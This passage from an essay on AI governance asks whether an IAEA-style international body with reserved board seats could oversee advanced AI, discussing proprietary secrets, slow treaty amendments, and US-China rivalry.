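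A government might still know less about its companies' AI than the companies do, and might put the companies' interests first. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. IAEA safeguards agreements address similar concerns by requiring the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets. An AI treaty could include the same duty, but it might not reassure companies, because a thief who copied a trained model's files could run the model elsewhere, while someone who stole a reactor design would still have to build the reactor.

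AI also changes faster than governments can amend treaties. The quickest amendment to the IAEA Board's composition took sixteen months to enter into force after the General Conference approved it. At the recent pace, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter would more than triple in that time. Governments faced a milder version of this problem in 1970, when Singapore's delegate compared Article VI, which sets the Board's composition, to "a hornets' nest", best disturbed as rarely as possible. He urged the other members to give up "their preoccupation with the present" and make the composition more flexible.

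The usual reply is that a phrase like "most advanced" can refer to different countries each year without an amendment. That flexibility helps only if members use it, and the IAEA's list of designated members has barely changed in twenty years. A fast-rising AI state would need more than flexible wording, perhaps a fixed date on which the board had to review its choices using new figures.

AI's concentration in two rival countries is the hardest difference for a defender of reserved seats to answer. The defender can reply that the United States and the Soviet Union dominated nuclear technology in the 1950s and still founded the IAEA together. Having only two essential members could even simplify negotiations, because fewer governments would have to agree on the central bargain.

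But the early IAEA required little of either superpower. Its safeguards mainly covered projects that it assisted, and neither country needed its help. An AI body that limited the most advanced systems would put its heaviest restrictions on the two states whose consent it needed most. At that time, the United States could also expect more support on the IAEA Board. The Soviet Union complained in 1961 that the Western powers and their allies had an "automatic voting majority". Neither the United States nor China could be sure of a majority on a new AI board. With one seat each, they could not block anything the other members agreed on, even by voting together.

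They might therefore settle the main terms between themselves and use the AI body only to check that both complied. The United States and North Korea negotiated a nuclear freeze in this way in 1994, and six governments, including those two and China, agreed on another in 2007. Both agreements relied on IAEA inspectors, although the agency had no part in the 2007 talks or in deciding its own role, according to the Belfer Center. If the United States and China did the same with AI, a reserved seat would matter less to them than their places in the private talks, and other countries would have little influence over the terms.
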